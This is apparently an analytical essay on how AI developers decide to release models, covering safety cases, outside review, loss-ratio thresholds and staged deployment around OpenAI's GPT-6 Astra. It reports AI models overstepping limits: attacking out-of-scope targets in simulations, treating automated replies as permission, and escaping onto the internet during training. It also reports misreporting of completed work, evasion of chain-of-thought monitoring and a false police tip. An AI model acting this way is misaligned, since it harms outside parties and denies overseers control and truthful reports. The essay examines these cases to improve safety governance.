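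AISI's test result conflicts with a broader claim in OpenAI's safety overview, which describes Astra as "stronger at respecting safety and security boundaries and staying within its authorized scope" than Sol. In AISI's test, Sol did better than Astra. OpenAI has other evidence for its claim, including the replay of internal coding tasks, so Astra may still be better on average. But a safety case could not assume that Astra is better on every kind of task.

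A more explicit instruction about scope made Astra much less likely to try to deliver malicious code. AISI's original prompts listed the networks in scope, which did not include the public internet. With those prompts, Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 26 of 50 runs across the ten scenarios that had most often led to misbehaviour. After AISI added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", it did so in 4 of 49. The 95% confidence interval for the second rate runs from about 2% to 20%, and it should be wider because the runs came from only ten scenarios.

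Astra also asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs in these scenarios, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. It always got an automated message telling it to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as permission. A person who answered "no" might have prevented some of the attacks, but an unattended agent may have nobody to answer its requests.

In AISI's view, the main limitation of its test is that Astra may have recognised the simulation. This could have made Astra seem more dangerous than it is, because it sometimes justified an attack by reasoning that the target wasn't real. In OpenAI's test, recognition could have had the opposite effect, since a model that suspects a honeypot has a reason to avoid it.

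Some evidence suggests that recognition does not fully explain AISI's result. OpenAI's system card included early AISI findings of attacks in 60 of 499 runs (12%). AISI then made the simulation more realistic and later reported a rate of 29%. If Astra had attacked only because it recognized the simulation, greater realism should have lowered the rate. The comparison is only suggestive, because AISI may also have changed other parts of the test or the way it counted attacks. Astra also sometimes attacked targets that it had earlier described as probably real.

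A LessWrong post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, argues that Astra improved most on tests resembling the Hugging Face incident, which would suggest that OpenAI fixed particular symptoms without fixing the cause. AISI's results make this plausible, but the post understates Astra's improvement elsewhere. According to the system card, the rate of falsifying data in a test by Apollo Research fell from 36% for Sol to 0.17% for Astra, but the post gives Sol's rate as 0.36%. The actual improvement is roughly 200-fold, on a task quite unlike the Hugging Face break-in. Apollo did not consider the low rates it found substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because it had only three days and the model often mentioned being evaluated.

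Neither OpenAI nor AISI included the production safeguards in these tests. AISI thinks the safeguards would probably have blocked much of the behaviour it saw. A reviewer would want AISI's scenarios run again with the safeguards on, to find out how many attacks they stop. OpenAI has since found related problems in its own tests of a later model. It dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model sometimes continued without asking for permission, according to Mint.

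### What outside reviewers can settle

An outside reviewer can prove that a problem exists even with limited access. Barrett and colleagues found gaps in DeepMind's argument by reading published documents. AISI had to run Astra to show that the model sometimes attacked outside targets in a simulation, but it did not need OpenAI's training data or source code.

A review that ends too early can report exploitable flaws as harmless. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that lets a model operate a computer. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers first thought that OpenAI's protections made the flaws useless to attackers. After further analysis, they combined the flaws with an attack on the agent itself, and the combined attack succeeded about half the time.

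Outsiders find it much harder to show that a problem is absent, especially when the developer controls what they can examine. METR's partner Redwood Research disclosed that OpenAI had limited the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in to the period from 7 to 13 July. The warning signs in May and June fell outside that period. The investigators also had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, though they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's.

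METR and Redwood had deeper access in a separate pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. Each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and speak with some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the reviewers could not independently disclose what it had removed. The reviewers found several weaknesses, so readers can be fairly confident that these existed. OpenAI said it had patched them in its production safeguards, but the reviewers did not verify the fixes.

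On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have a team of six inside the company for four months. According to terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish a finding from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

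Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can interview, and that Transluce sees only the models and documents OpenAI approves. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the terms the article describes do limit the assessors. thezvi welcomed the agreements but noted that they fall short of the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman had earlier pledged.

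These limits make favourable findings less informative than unfavourable ones. If a developer can keep reviewers from finding a problem, the reviewers may report nothing wrong whether or not one exists. A serious flaw found despite the restrictions is much harder to dismiss.

Reviewers also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers it suspected of leaking information about model designs to an outside researcher. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI cited violations of its rules on sensitive information, while the three dispute its account and fear that the firings will help close a channel for outside oversight. Anthropic has promised METR "employee-like access", but Anthropic's staff are not expected to share model architectures. Withholding them could matter for safety, because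 the fired researchers had warned that some new designs might make models harder to understand or control.

Barrett and colleagues accept that developers have legitimate reasons to keep some information secret, but want them to disclose that the hidden evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers. A review should also list what the reviewers asked for and did not receive, who chose the people they interviewed, and which claims they had no time to test. A reader could then identify each unsupported step in the safety case, even without knowing what the missing evidence contains.

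## Setting the rule that turns evidence into a decision

Even after a safety case passes outside review, there is still some probability that the model is unsafe. Someone has to decide how small that probability must be before release. The answer depends on how bad it would be to release an unsafe model and how bad it would be to hold back a safe one. A developer can weigh these outcomes as Jeffrey's skater weighed a soaking against an afternoon on the ice.

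### From costs to a threshold

Suppose a developer must either release a model or withhold it. Releasing an unsafe model causes a loss, and so does withholding a safe one. If *q* is the probability that the model is unsafe, the expected loss from releasing it is *q* times the first loss, and the expected loss from withholding it is (1 − *q*) times the second. Releasing is the better choice when its expected loss is smaller, which happens when the odds *q*/(1 − *q*) are below 1/*L*, where the loss ratio *L* is the loss from releasing an unsafe model divided by the loss from withholding a safe one.

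Kaur combines this rule with the likelihood ratio. The odds after a test are the prior odds *O* multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the result, so a null result justifies release only if its likelihood ratio is at most 1/(*L* × *O*). If an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before the test, the ratio must be 0.01 or less. A ratio of 0.01 lowers the probability that the model is unsafe from 50% to just under 1%.

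The number of clean trials needed depends on how rare the harm is. Kaur assumes a safe model has half the harm rate of an unsafe one, and calculates that 915 clean trials are enough if the unsafe rate is one in 100. The developer needs 9,204 if the rate is one in 1,000 and 92,097 if it is one in 10,000. The last figure is close to the most trials Kaur thinks feasible.

The next table applies the same formula to other loss ratios and prior beliefs, for an unsafe rate of one in 100. For a rate of one in 10,000, every figure would be about 100 times larger.

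| Loss ratio | Clean trials if the model is 10% likely to be unsafe beforehand | If 50% likely | If 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 458 | 894 |
| 100 | 478 | 915 | 1,351 |
| 1,000 | 936 | 1,372 | 1,808 |
| 10,000 | 1,393 | 1,829 | 2,265 |

Multiplying the loss ratio by ten adds only about 457 trials, because the number of trials needed grows with the logarithm of *L* × *O*. If the harm is ten times rarer, the test needs ten times as many trials. Executives who disagree tenfold about how bad an unsafe release would be may therefore still agree on a test, but a tenfold disagreement about the harm rate changes what kind of test is feasible.

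If a developer requires 915 trials without a failure, it will withhold nearly every acceptable model, because a model with the acceptable failure rate of one in 200 would pass only about 1% of the time. It is better to allow failures and count them. Each failure doubles the odds that the model is unsafe, and about 138 more trials without a failure halve them. A developer that sees one failure can still release the model after 1,053 trials in total, and one that sees five can release it after 1,608. An acceptable model would need about 3,000 trials on average.

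If the trials share a doubtful assumption, the rule may be impossible to meet. In the earlier safety-case example, an unsafe model had a 10% chance of recognising the tests and so passing them all, which means the likelihood ratio of a clean result can't fall below 0.1. If the odds start even, no number of clean trials can justify release at a loss ratio above 10.

Skilled testers could meet the rule with far fewer trials. Assuming the success rates in Kaur's earlier illustration, a loss ratio of 100 and even odds, three independent clean campaigns would satisfy it, and two would fall just short.

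### Who should set the numbers

Most of the harm from an unsafe release falls on people outside the company, while the company loses revenue during a delay. A developer that counts only its own losses will probably set the loss ratio too low. Delay can harm outsiders too, since a model that finds software flaws can help defenders fix them. Someone answerable both to people harmed by an unsafe release and to people harmed by a delay, such as a regulator, should therefore set the ratio. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a similar ideal for safety arguments in general, in which third parties decide which developers must make them and which arguments are adequate. The ratio rises with the number of users exposed to the harm, so it can differ between stages of a release.

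The safety team is better placed to estimate the prior odds, using its record with earlier models and any problems during training. It should do so before seeing the test results, so that it doesn't count the same evidence twice. An outsider should check the estimate, because a very low prior can make the tests irrelevant. If the prior odds that the model is unsafe are one to 1,000 and the loss ratio is 100, the likelihood ratio must exceed 10 to block release, so the developer could release the model even after a result ten times as likely from an unsafe model as from a safe one.

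### The rules developers use now

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind state their release rules in words and do not specify a loss ratio. The rules combine capability thresholds, a "cannot rule out" standard, comparison with other models and expert judgement. Each of these corresponds to part of the calculation above.

A capability threshold usually triggers safeguards and does not by itself block a release. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a model with High capability to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before deployment, and a model with Critical capability to have them during development as well. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting this policy as its models approached or crossed the thresholds. OpenAI's newer *Frontier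 Governance Framework*, which covers its legal obligations, defines severe harm to include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. It forbids deployment if the risk remaining after safeguards exceeds "acceptable" levels, but does not define "acceptable" as a probability.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also sets alert thresholds, meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical capability level. The company considers a model acceptable to release if it reaches none of the framework's capability levels, so a null result from capability tests can be enough by itself to justify release.

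OpenAI applied the "cannot rule out" standard to GPT-6 Astra on 7 August, within days of the relevant tests. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended monitoring to all the model's agentic uses. A developer might act on such weak evidence to reduce expected loss. Unnecessary safeguards usually do much less harm than missing ones, so even a modest probability of danger justifies adding them. The standard does not determine how good the safeguards must be before release.

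Comparing an unsafe model with those already available lowers the estimated harm from releasing it. Google DeepMind reasons that if similarly capable models are already public with few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk. That may be true of each release, but the total risk can keep growing while every developer uses the others' models as its baseline. OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It says it would first confirm that the risk landscape has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

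Anthropic relies most openly on expert judgement. It recommends that all frontier developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophic risk is contained, but does not promise to meet that standard regardless of what competitors do. Its earlier policy did promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever others did. Anthropic now commits to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it:

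- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make the strong argument or no longer has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

In other situations, Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer, but no particular test result requires it to. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that being honest about these constraints is better than keeping commitments the company would not follow. It also raises the concern that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

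| Developer | What would block a release | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Remaining risk above an "acceptable" level, until stronger safeguards reduce it | Company leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group |
| Anthropic | No fixed result; delay is promised in the two situations above | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if comparison with other models plays a major role |
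| Google DeepMind | A critical capability level reached, with remaining risk judged unacceptable after safeguards | Internal governance bodies |

Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

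In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic scored highest, at 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most described major steps like pausing development with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", and it was unclear who had the final decision or a veto.

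The assessment predates all three companies' latest documents, and it measured written commitments, which may differ from practice. But its main criticism still applies to the current versions. A reader can learn which dangers each company tests for and who decides, but usually not which test result would change the decision.

### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in ChatGPT and Codex in October, about a month after GPT-6 Astra. In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by thezvi, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, attributed the decision to internal alignment tests, which had found the new model worse than GPT-6 Astra in two areas.

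One problem was with "scope authorization", or staying within what the user has allowed. GPT-6.1 Astra would push ahead with a task without asking permission, and sometimes used external tools and services when that might be unsafe. The other was with honest reporting, because the model did not always tell users truthfully what it had or had not done. Each problem makes the other worse, since a user who gets a false report may not discover that the agent exceeded its permissions. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* notes that the model that had got onto the internet during training eight days earlier was a different one.

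GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to what OpenAI calls "laziness", giving up when a task becomes difficult. In a statement reported by CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain described a trade-off between "staying within scope" and avoiding laziness when the model "hits friction". An agent that stops at every obstacle is of little use, but a very persistent one may bypass an obstacle that someone put there deliberately. A release rule based on one average score could miss this problem because better persistence would offset worse respect for permissions, so the rule needs a separate limit for each.

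Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but OpenAI's statements to reporters gave neither the model's scores nor the cutoff. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell how far the model fell short or whether OpenAI had set the bar before seeing the results. OpenAI's governance framework doesn't settle this either, because its tiers for loss of control describe what a model can do, such as evade monitoring, and not how often it may exceed its permissions.

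Withholding the model probably hurt OpenAI less than cancelling a whole generation would have, because customers still had GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI planned to reuse the same base model. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the company would look for the root cause and then apply more reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. Chief executive Sam Altman called the decision part of the "normal course" of business. It still had a competitive downside, since thezvi thought Claude Opus 5.5 gave Anthropic a clear lead at the time. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes give up a release because of alignment tests, but weaker evidence of what it would do if it had no recent model to sell.

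Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* quoted several researchers who welcomed the decision. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford said that such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process and called for independent oversight. Barez also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may not fix the underlying problem. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, noted that groups of agents can behave in ways that tests of a single agent don't predict, and added that the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

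OpenAI did not say whether it would keep testing the model internally, according to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. The answer matters because an agent that exceeds its permissions can also do damage inside the company, where it may have access to more sensitive systems.

OpenAI released its next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that the model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. The system card, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, especially those of agents' work, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting what it had done.

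This suggests that OpenAI had reversed much of the regression, but honest reporting was still a weakness. The quoted comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't show how much OpenAI improved on the withheld version. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring. So a score similar to GPT-6 Astra's is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it was for GPT-6 Astra.

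GPT-6.2 Astra was also OpenAI's first outside release to reach the High threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI strengthened its monitoring and restricted the version with fewer cybersecurity refusals to a smaller group of approved users, so the case for release depended partly on safeguards outside the model. OpenAI did not publish a cutoff, so readers can't tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra had missed or whether OpenAI accepted a lower one because of the stronger safeguards.

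### Are the numbers invented?

A developer that refuses to state a loss ratio still acts as if it had one. A critic could object that nobody can measure this ratio for an AI-enabled catastrophe, and that a formula only makes guesses look scientific, but the formula can still be used to calculate the ratio that a decision implies. In the earlier example of 520 clean prompts, the likelihood ratio was 0.77. Starting from even odds, releasing a model on that result makes sense only if an unsafe release is at most 1.3 times as bad as needlessly withholding a safe model. Few executives would defend that figure in public, so calculating it before release gives them a chance to reconsider the decision.

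The loss ratio also need not be precise. With even starting odds and an unsafe rate of one in 100, raising the ratio ten-thousandfold, from 100 to one million, only about triples the number of clean trials required, from 915 to 2,743.

The objection applies more strongly to the harm rates. Kaur acknowledges that published estimates for leading models are sparse and that the paper's rates are assumptions. If a developer defines a safe model as one with a tenth of the unsafe rate instead of half, the number of trials needed falls from 915 to 509. Someone who wants to release a model could choose the more convenient definition and present the result as purely mathematical.

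A developer can guard against this by calculating the decision for a range of plausible values. If release is justified across the range, the exact figures don't matter. If the decision changes within the range, the executives know which assumption it depends on and can ask for better evidence about it. The formula is more useful for exposing such assumptions than for making the decision automatically.

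### Fixing the rule before testing

Commercial pressure is a harder problem, because a company that has spent months on a model has a strong reason to decide that a disappointing result is good enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification. It argued that an explicit risk tolerance helps because it gives outsiders a reference point for noticing when a company lowers its standard.

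The developer should therefore write down its rule before testing. Kaur recommends registering the harm categories, the rates the test should detect, the sampling strategy and the decision criteria, and publishing the loss ratio and prior odds with the results. The rule should also set a maximum number of trials and specify what happens if the result supports neither release nor rejection.

The team does not need to fix the number of trials in advance. If a model has the unsafe harm rate, the chance that the likelihood ratio ever falls to 0.01 is at most 1%, however often the team checks. The team can therefore stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. This limit holds only if the trials are independent and the model does not change during testing.

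Anthropic's experience suggests a limit to fixing tests in advance. In October 2024 it removed prespecified evaluations from its policy and instead required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from dangerous capabilities. It explained that predefined tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. These are good reasons not to commit to a test for years, but a developer can still set the test and the cutoff for one model a week before running the test.

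Sometimes a developer will find a real fault in its rule after seeing the result. Google DeepMind similarly allows for changing an alert threshold if a model reaches it but the company judges that the model is still far from the critical level. This can be reasonable, because an alert is supposed to come early. But the developer should publish the verdicts under both the old and new rules, so that readers can see whether the change made the release possible.

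A rule that only the developer can see or enforce offers limited protection. The developer could give a copy to a regulator or outside auditor before testing, which would at least prevent it from quietly changing the cutoff. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published framework, although what counts as a violation is unclear. Such a law may encourage developers to write vague rules, which are harder to break. A regulator could counter this by requiring each framework to include a numerical limit or a specific result that would stop a release.

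Executives also need some freedom to override the rule, because no one can anticipate every problem. They should be able to withhold a model that passes without proving it is dangerous. Releasing a model that fails should require a written reason and approval from someone who does not gain from the launch. OpenAI states that its Safety Advisory Group and a board committee "may" review and oversee its decisions, which does not make their approval a condition. thezvi would give vetoes to people at several levels, including the board and technical staff. More vetoes would make false certification rarer but needless delays more common, so a company should consider the loss ratio when deciding how many to allow.

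## Designing the stages and deciding when to widen access

Under the rule in the previous section, a developer either releases a model or withholds it. Staged release adds the option of letting a few people use the model and learning from what happens. This helps only if the result could change the next decision, so the developer should plan each stage as an experiment and decide in advance how it will respond to each possible result.

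### A stage as an experiment

Consider again the coding agent from the invented safety case. Its developer claimed that the agent would attempt to break into an outside system in at most one task per 1,000, and that a monitor would stop 99% of attempts. Suppose the agent has completed 3,000 tasks without an attempt, and the developer now wants to give it to 50 business customers, who will run about 30,000 tasks. If the true rate is exactly at the limit, the developer should expect 30 attempts. It could adopt these rules before the stage begins:

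| Attempts in 30,000 tasks | Decision | Chance of this count if the rate is exactly at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 or fewer | Widen access | Under 4% |
| 21 to 40 | Hold access at this level and collect more data | About 93% |
| 41 or more | Withdraw the agent | Just over 3% |

An agent with half the permitted rate would qualify for wider access about 92% of the time, and one with double the permitted rate would almost certainly be withdrawn. These figures treat the tasks as independent. A few thousand similar tasks from fifty customers would provide less information.

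The developer counts attempted break-ins because successful ones would be too rare to be useful. If the agent broke in at the claimed limit of once per 100,000 tasks, there would still be a 74% chance of seeing no successful break-ins during the stage. If even one does occur, the developer should withdraw the agent while investigating.

A decision to hold needs a condition for ending it. The developer could run another 30,000 tasks under the same rules, but each new batch gives an unacceptable agent another chance to pass, so the developer should also limit the number of batches. A post on the Alignment Forum, *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, criticises OpenAI's condition as circular. OpenAI's framework says the company halts development of a model with critical cyber capability until it has specified safeguards that meet a "Critical standard", but it has never published that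 standard. Even if OpenAI followed this process, outsiders would not know what had changed when development resumed.

The length of a stage depends on how long harm takes to happen and be discovered, as well as on the number of tasks. Fifty businesses might run 30,000 tasks in a week. But Anthropic took more than two months to discover that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent the police a false tip, so a 30-day stage that included the incident would have ended before Anthropic knew about it. Testing by specialists also takes weeks. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks under the European Union's code of practice, and that METR had access to GPT-5 for four weeks before its release. A stage in which the developer waits for users to discover new uses and misuses should probably last at least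 as long.

Real use can also show that a test was too pessimistic. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about the evaluation itself. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one might expect a model to behave better when it knows it is being tested. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing them.

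### When a small stage can have a laxer threshold

A developer may think it needs less evidence to admit a few users than to admit everyone, and the threshold calculation seems to support this. With even odds that the model is unsafe, and a harm rate of one in 100 if it is, a loss ratio of 100 required 915 clean trials. A ratio of 2 for a small first stage would require only 138.

Requiring only 138 trials is a large concession, because a model with the unsafe rate would pass them 25% of the time, and the developer would open the stage with a one-in-three chance that the model is unsafe. This would be reasonable only if the loss ratio really had fallen to 2, and having fewer users doesn't by itself lower the ratio. Limiting a model to 1% of users reduces both the harm it can do to them if it is unsafe and the loss from needlessly withholding it from them if it is safe.

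The table compares a full release to ten million people with three versions of a first stage for 100,000. The losses are in arbitrary units.

| Release | Loss if the model is unsafe | Loss from withholding a safe model | Loss ratio | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 100 | 1 | 100 | 915 |
| 1% of users | 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 915 |
| 1% of users, with harm stopped after 2 days instead of 100 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2 | 138 |
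| 1% of users, where any one of them could cause the whole loss | 63 | 0.01 | About 6,300 | About 1,740 |

In the third row, the ratio falls because the developer watches the small stage closely and stops the harm 50 times sooner. The developer must have good grounds for expecting to do this. If it would take the developer 100 days to notice the harm in either case, the threshold should stay where it was.

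The last row assumes that one person in 100,000 would use the model to cause a catastrophe, and that one such person is enough. A full release would almost certainly reach such a person, and a first stage of 100,000 randomly chosen users would have a 63% chance of including one. The first stage therefore reduces the benefits a hundredfold but the expected harm by only about a third, so it needs a stricter threshold than the full release. Vetting that kept out 99% of the dangerous users would reduce the expected harm about a hundredfold too, but that still wouldn't justify a looser threshold than for the full release. For this kind of harm, vetting users matters much more than limiting their number.

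A developer can also count what it would learn from a small stage as a benefit. If it withholds a safe model, it misses that chance to learn, which makes the loss from withholding larger and the loss ratio lower. It can count this benefit only if it has a plan for learning something from the stage.

### What a clean stage supports

If a stage ends with no incidents in *n* uses, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the harm rate at about 3/*n*. A next stage ten times larger could therefore have about 30 incidents without contradicting the earlier result. This is why the coding agent's 3,000 clean tasks were compatible with 30 attempts in the next 30,000.

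Thirty is a cautious upper limit, not a forecast. To calculate the chance that the next *m* uses will also be clean, the developer has to state what it believed about the harm rate beforehand. A simple choice is a uniform prior, which treats every harm rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The chance is then the average of (1 − *p*)^(*n* + *m*) over all values of *p*, divided by the average of (1 − *p*)^*n*, which equals (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). If the next stage is the same size as the last, the chance is about 50%. If it is ten times as large, the chance is about 9%. For a 95% chance, the next stage could be only about a nineteenth as large as the last.

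Neither a developer nor an airline could expand on those terms. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) sought to explain how regulators can certify an aircraft whose software must never fail catastrophically in the whole fleet's lifetime. Flight tests might provide 1,000 flights, while the Airbus A320 series had already made more than 62 million.

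Their answer depends on a possibility that the uniform prior effectively rules out, namely that the software has no dangerous fault at all. If the probability of this is *p*₀, and faulty software would fail on each flight with probability *q*, the chance of completing *n* flights without a failure is:

*p*₀ + (1 − *p*₀)(1 − *q*)^*n*

Only the second term depends on *n*, and it shrinks as the flights accumulate. If checks during development justify 99% confidence that the software is free of dangerous faults, the chance of a lifetime without a dangerous failure is at least 99%, however many flights there are.

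The regulator also wants protection in case there is a fault, and staging helps provide it. At first, the regulator needs confidence only in the first six months, when few aircraft of the new type are flying. If those months are clean, they help justify the next six with a larger fleet. Rushby and colleagues call this "bootstrapping". They find that it works when *p*₀ is above 90% and the clean flights so far number more than about a tenth of the flights ahead. At that rate, 1,000 test flights could grow into more than 100 million flights in five stages.

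The next table shows how much the starting belief matters. The last two columns use the formula with whatever value of *q* gives the worst result after a clean stage.

| Size of next stage | Chance it is clean, with a uniform prior | If *p*₀ is 50% | If *p*₀ is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the last | 50% | At least 83% | At least 97% |
| 10 times larger | 9% | At least 60% | At least 93% |
| 100 times larger | 1% | At least 52% | At least 91% |

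Rushby and colleagues offered this as a theory of why certification works and proposed experiments to test it, including asking certifiers what values of *p*₀ they would accept. Other researchers have since adapted it to self-driving cars. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes work by Bishop and colleagues that ties each stage of deployment to a conservative estimate of the chance of operating without failure for a limited period ahead.

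Whether AI developers can use this argument depends on the kind of harm. If a model can't write exploits, it has no relevant fault, and good capability tests might justify a high *p*₀. But Astra can write them, and only its training and safeguards stop it from doing so for the wrong person. Few people would bet that no prompt can get past those safeguards, so *p*₀ is close to zero and the floor disappears. Aviation standards also let assessors trace each requirement to the code that implements it, but nobody can yet inspect a language model this way. When safeguards are what prevent a harm, a stage without incidents supports only modest growth, and the developer has to rely more on detecting and stopping the harm quickly.

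### When the next users are different

All the figures above depend on the assumption that the next stage differs from the last only in length or size. Usually the users differ too, because developers tend to start with the ones they trust most.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) examines how much a clean record still counts as evidence after such a change. In its example, a self-driving car has driven safely in a city through the winter and will now drive there in summer. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, because difficult conditions make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. The assessor also starts out 80% confident, for each season, that the car fails in at most one driving scenario per 10,000.

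The assessor wants to know whether the summer failure rate is below one in 1,000. After 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter record, the most cautious calculation gives 84.4% confidence that it is. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises this to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would. Further winter driving adds less and less confidence, because it can't remove the doubt about whether summer is no worse than winter.

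These inputs are invented, and the exchange rate of 1,000 to 120 would not carry over to an AI model. Whether conditions get easier or harder matters more. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues consider a move to conditions that are probably easier, but a developer that opens a model to the public after a trial with vetted companies is moving to harder ones. The 90% confidence that made the old record useful would then be hard to defend.

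A developer can still adjust roughly for the difference between vetted users and the public, just as it can for the difference between tests and real use. If dangerous requests are up to 20 times as common among the public, an upper bound of one incident per 1,000 uses by vetted users becomes one per 50 uses by the public.

The early stage of a model's release would be more informative if it included some users who are more likely to misuse it. A developer could admit a small random sample of ordinary subscribers alongside its trusted partners and report results for the two groups separately. For harms that one person can cause, even a small sample may be too dangerous, and the developer would have to hire testers to attack the model instead.

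### What early stages miss

An early stage that reveals no problems can be misleading, partly because its users were selected and partly because some failures are rare. A failure that happens once in a million uses has only about a 3% chance of appearing in 30,000 uses.

Attackers can also wait out a delay. The software platform GitHub has a tool, Dependabot, that automatically offers programmers new versions of the packages they depend on. In September 2025 an attacker put malicious code into packages with more than two billion downloads a week, and the bad versions were online for about two hours. Dependabot now waits at least three days before offering a new version. Help Net Security's *GitHub delays version updates so malware gets caught first* (2026) describes a review of 21 attacks, which found that people usually caught the malicious version within hours, so a short wait would have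 blocked most of them. A GitHub product manager acknowledged that the delay does little against attackers who play "a longer game", for example by leaving a backdoor dormant.

A short stage has the same strengths and weaknesses. It will probably reveal a safeguard that hundreds of people break on the first day, but is unlikely to reveal a jailbreak that a criminal group is saving until it can reach more users and victims. GitHub exempts security fixes from the wait because delaying a fix leaves a known flaw open. AI developers should likewise be able to release an urgent safeguard change without taking it through every stage.

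If the developer updates the model halfway through a stage of 30,000 clean uses, only the last 15,000 are direct evidence about the new version, and the upper limit on its harm rate doubles. The earlier uses are still some evidence if the developer has good reason to think the new version is no worse, but that often isn't the case. According to thezvi, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol had become less resistant to jailbreaks, and partly solved the problem by adjusting when the models refuse high-risk requests. Ten weeks of public use of GPT-6 Astra could not have justified a claim about how well its successor resists attacks.

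Careless record-keeping can also make the evidence from a stage misleading. Salako and Muhammad examine a safety monitor in a self-driving car that either approves the car's next move or intervenes. A log that counts the monitor's errors without recording whether it intervened needlessly or failed to intervene can lead even a cautious assessor to dangerously optimistic conclusions. Interventions are also hard to score. If the car brakes and nothing happens, someone has to work out what would have happened if it had not braked.

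Developers that use monitors to stop AI agents face the same difficulty. A hundred stopped tasks could mean that the monitor prevented a hundred break-ins or that it interrupted a hundred innocent people. The developer has to keep enough of a record of each task to find out which, and has to decide before it sees the totals how it will tell the difference.

### GPT-6 Astra's first days

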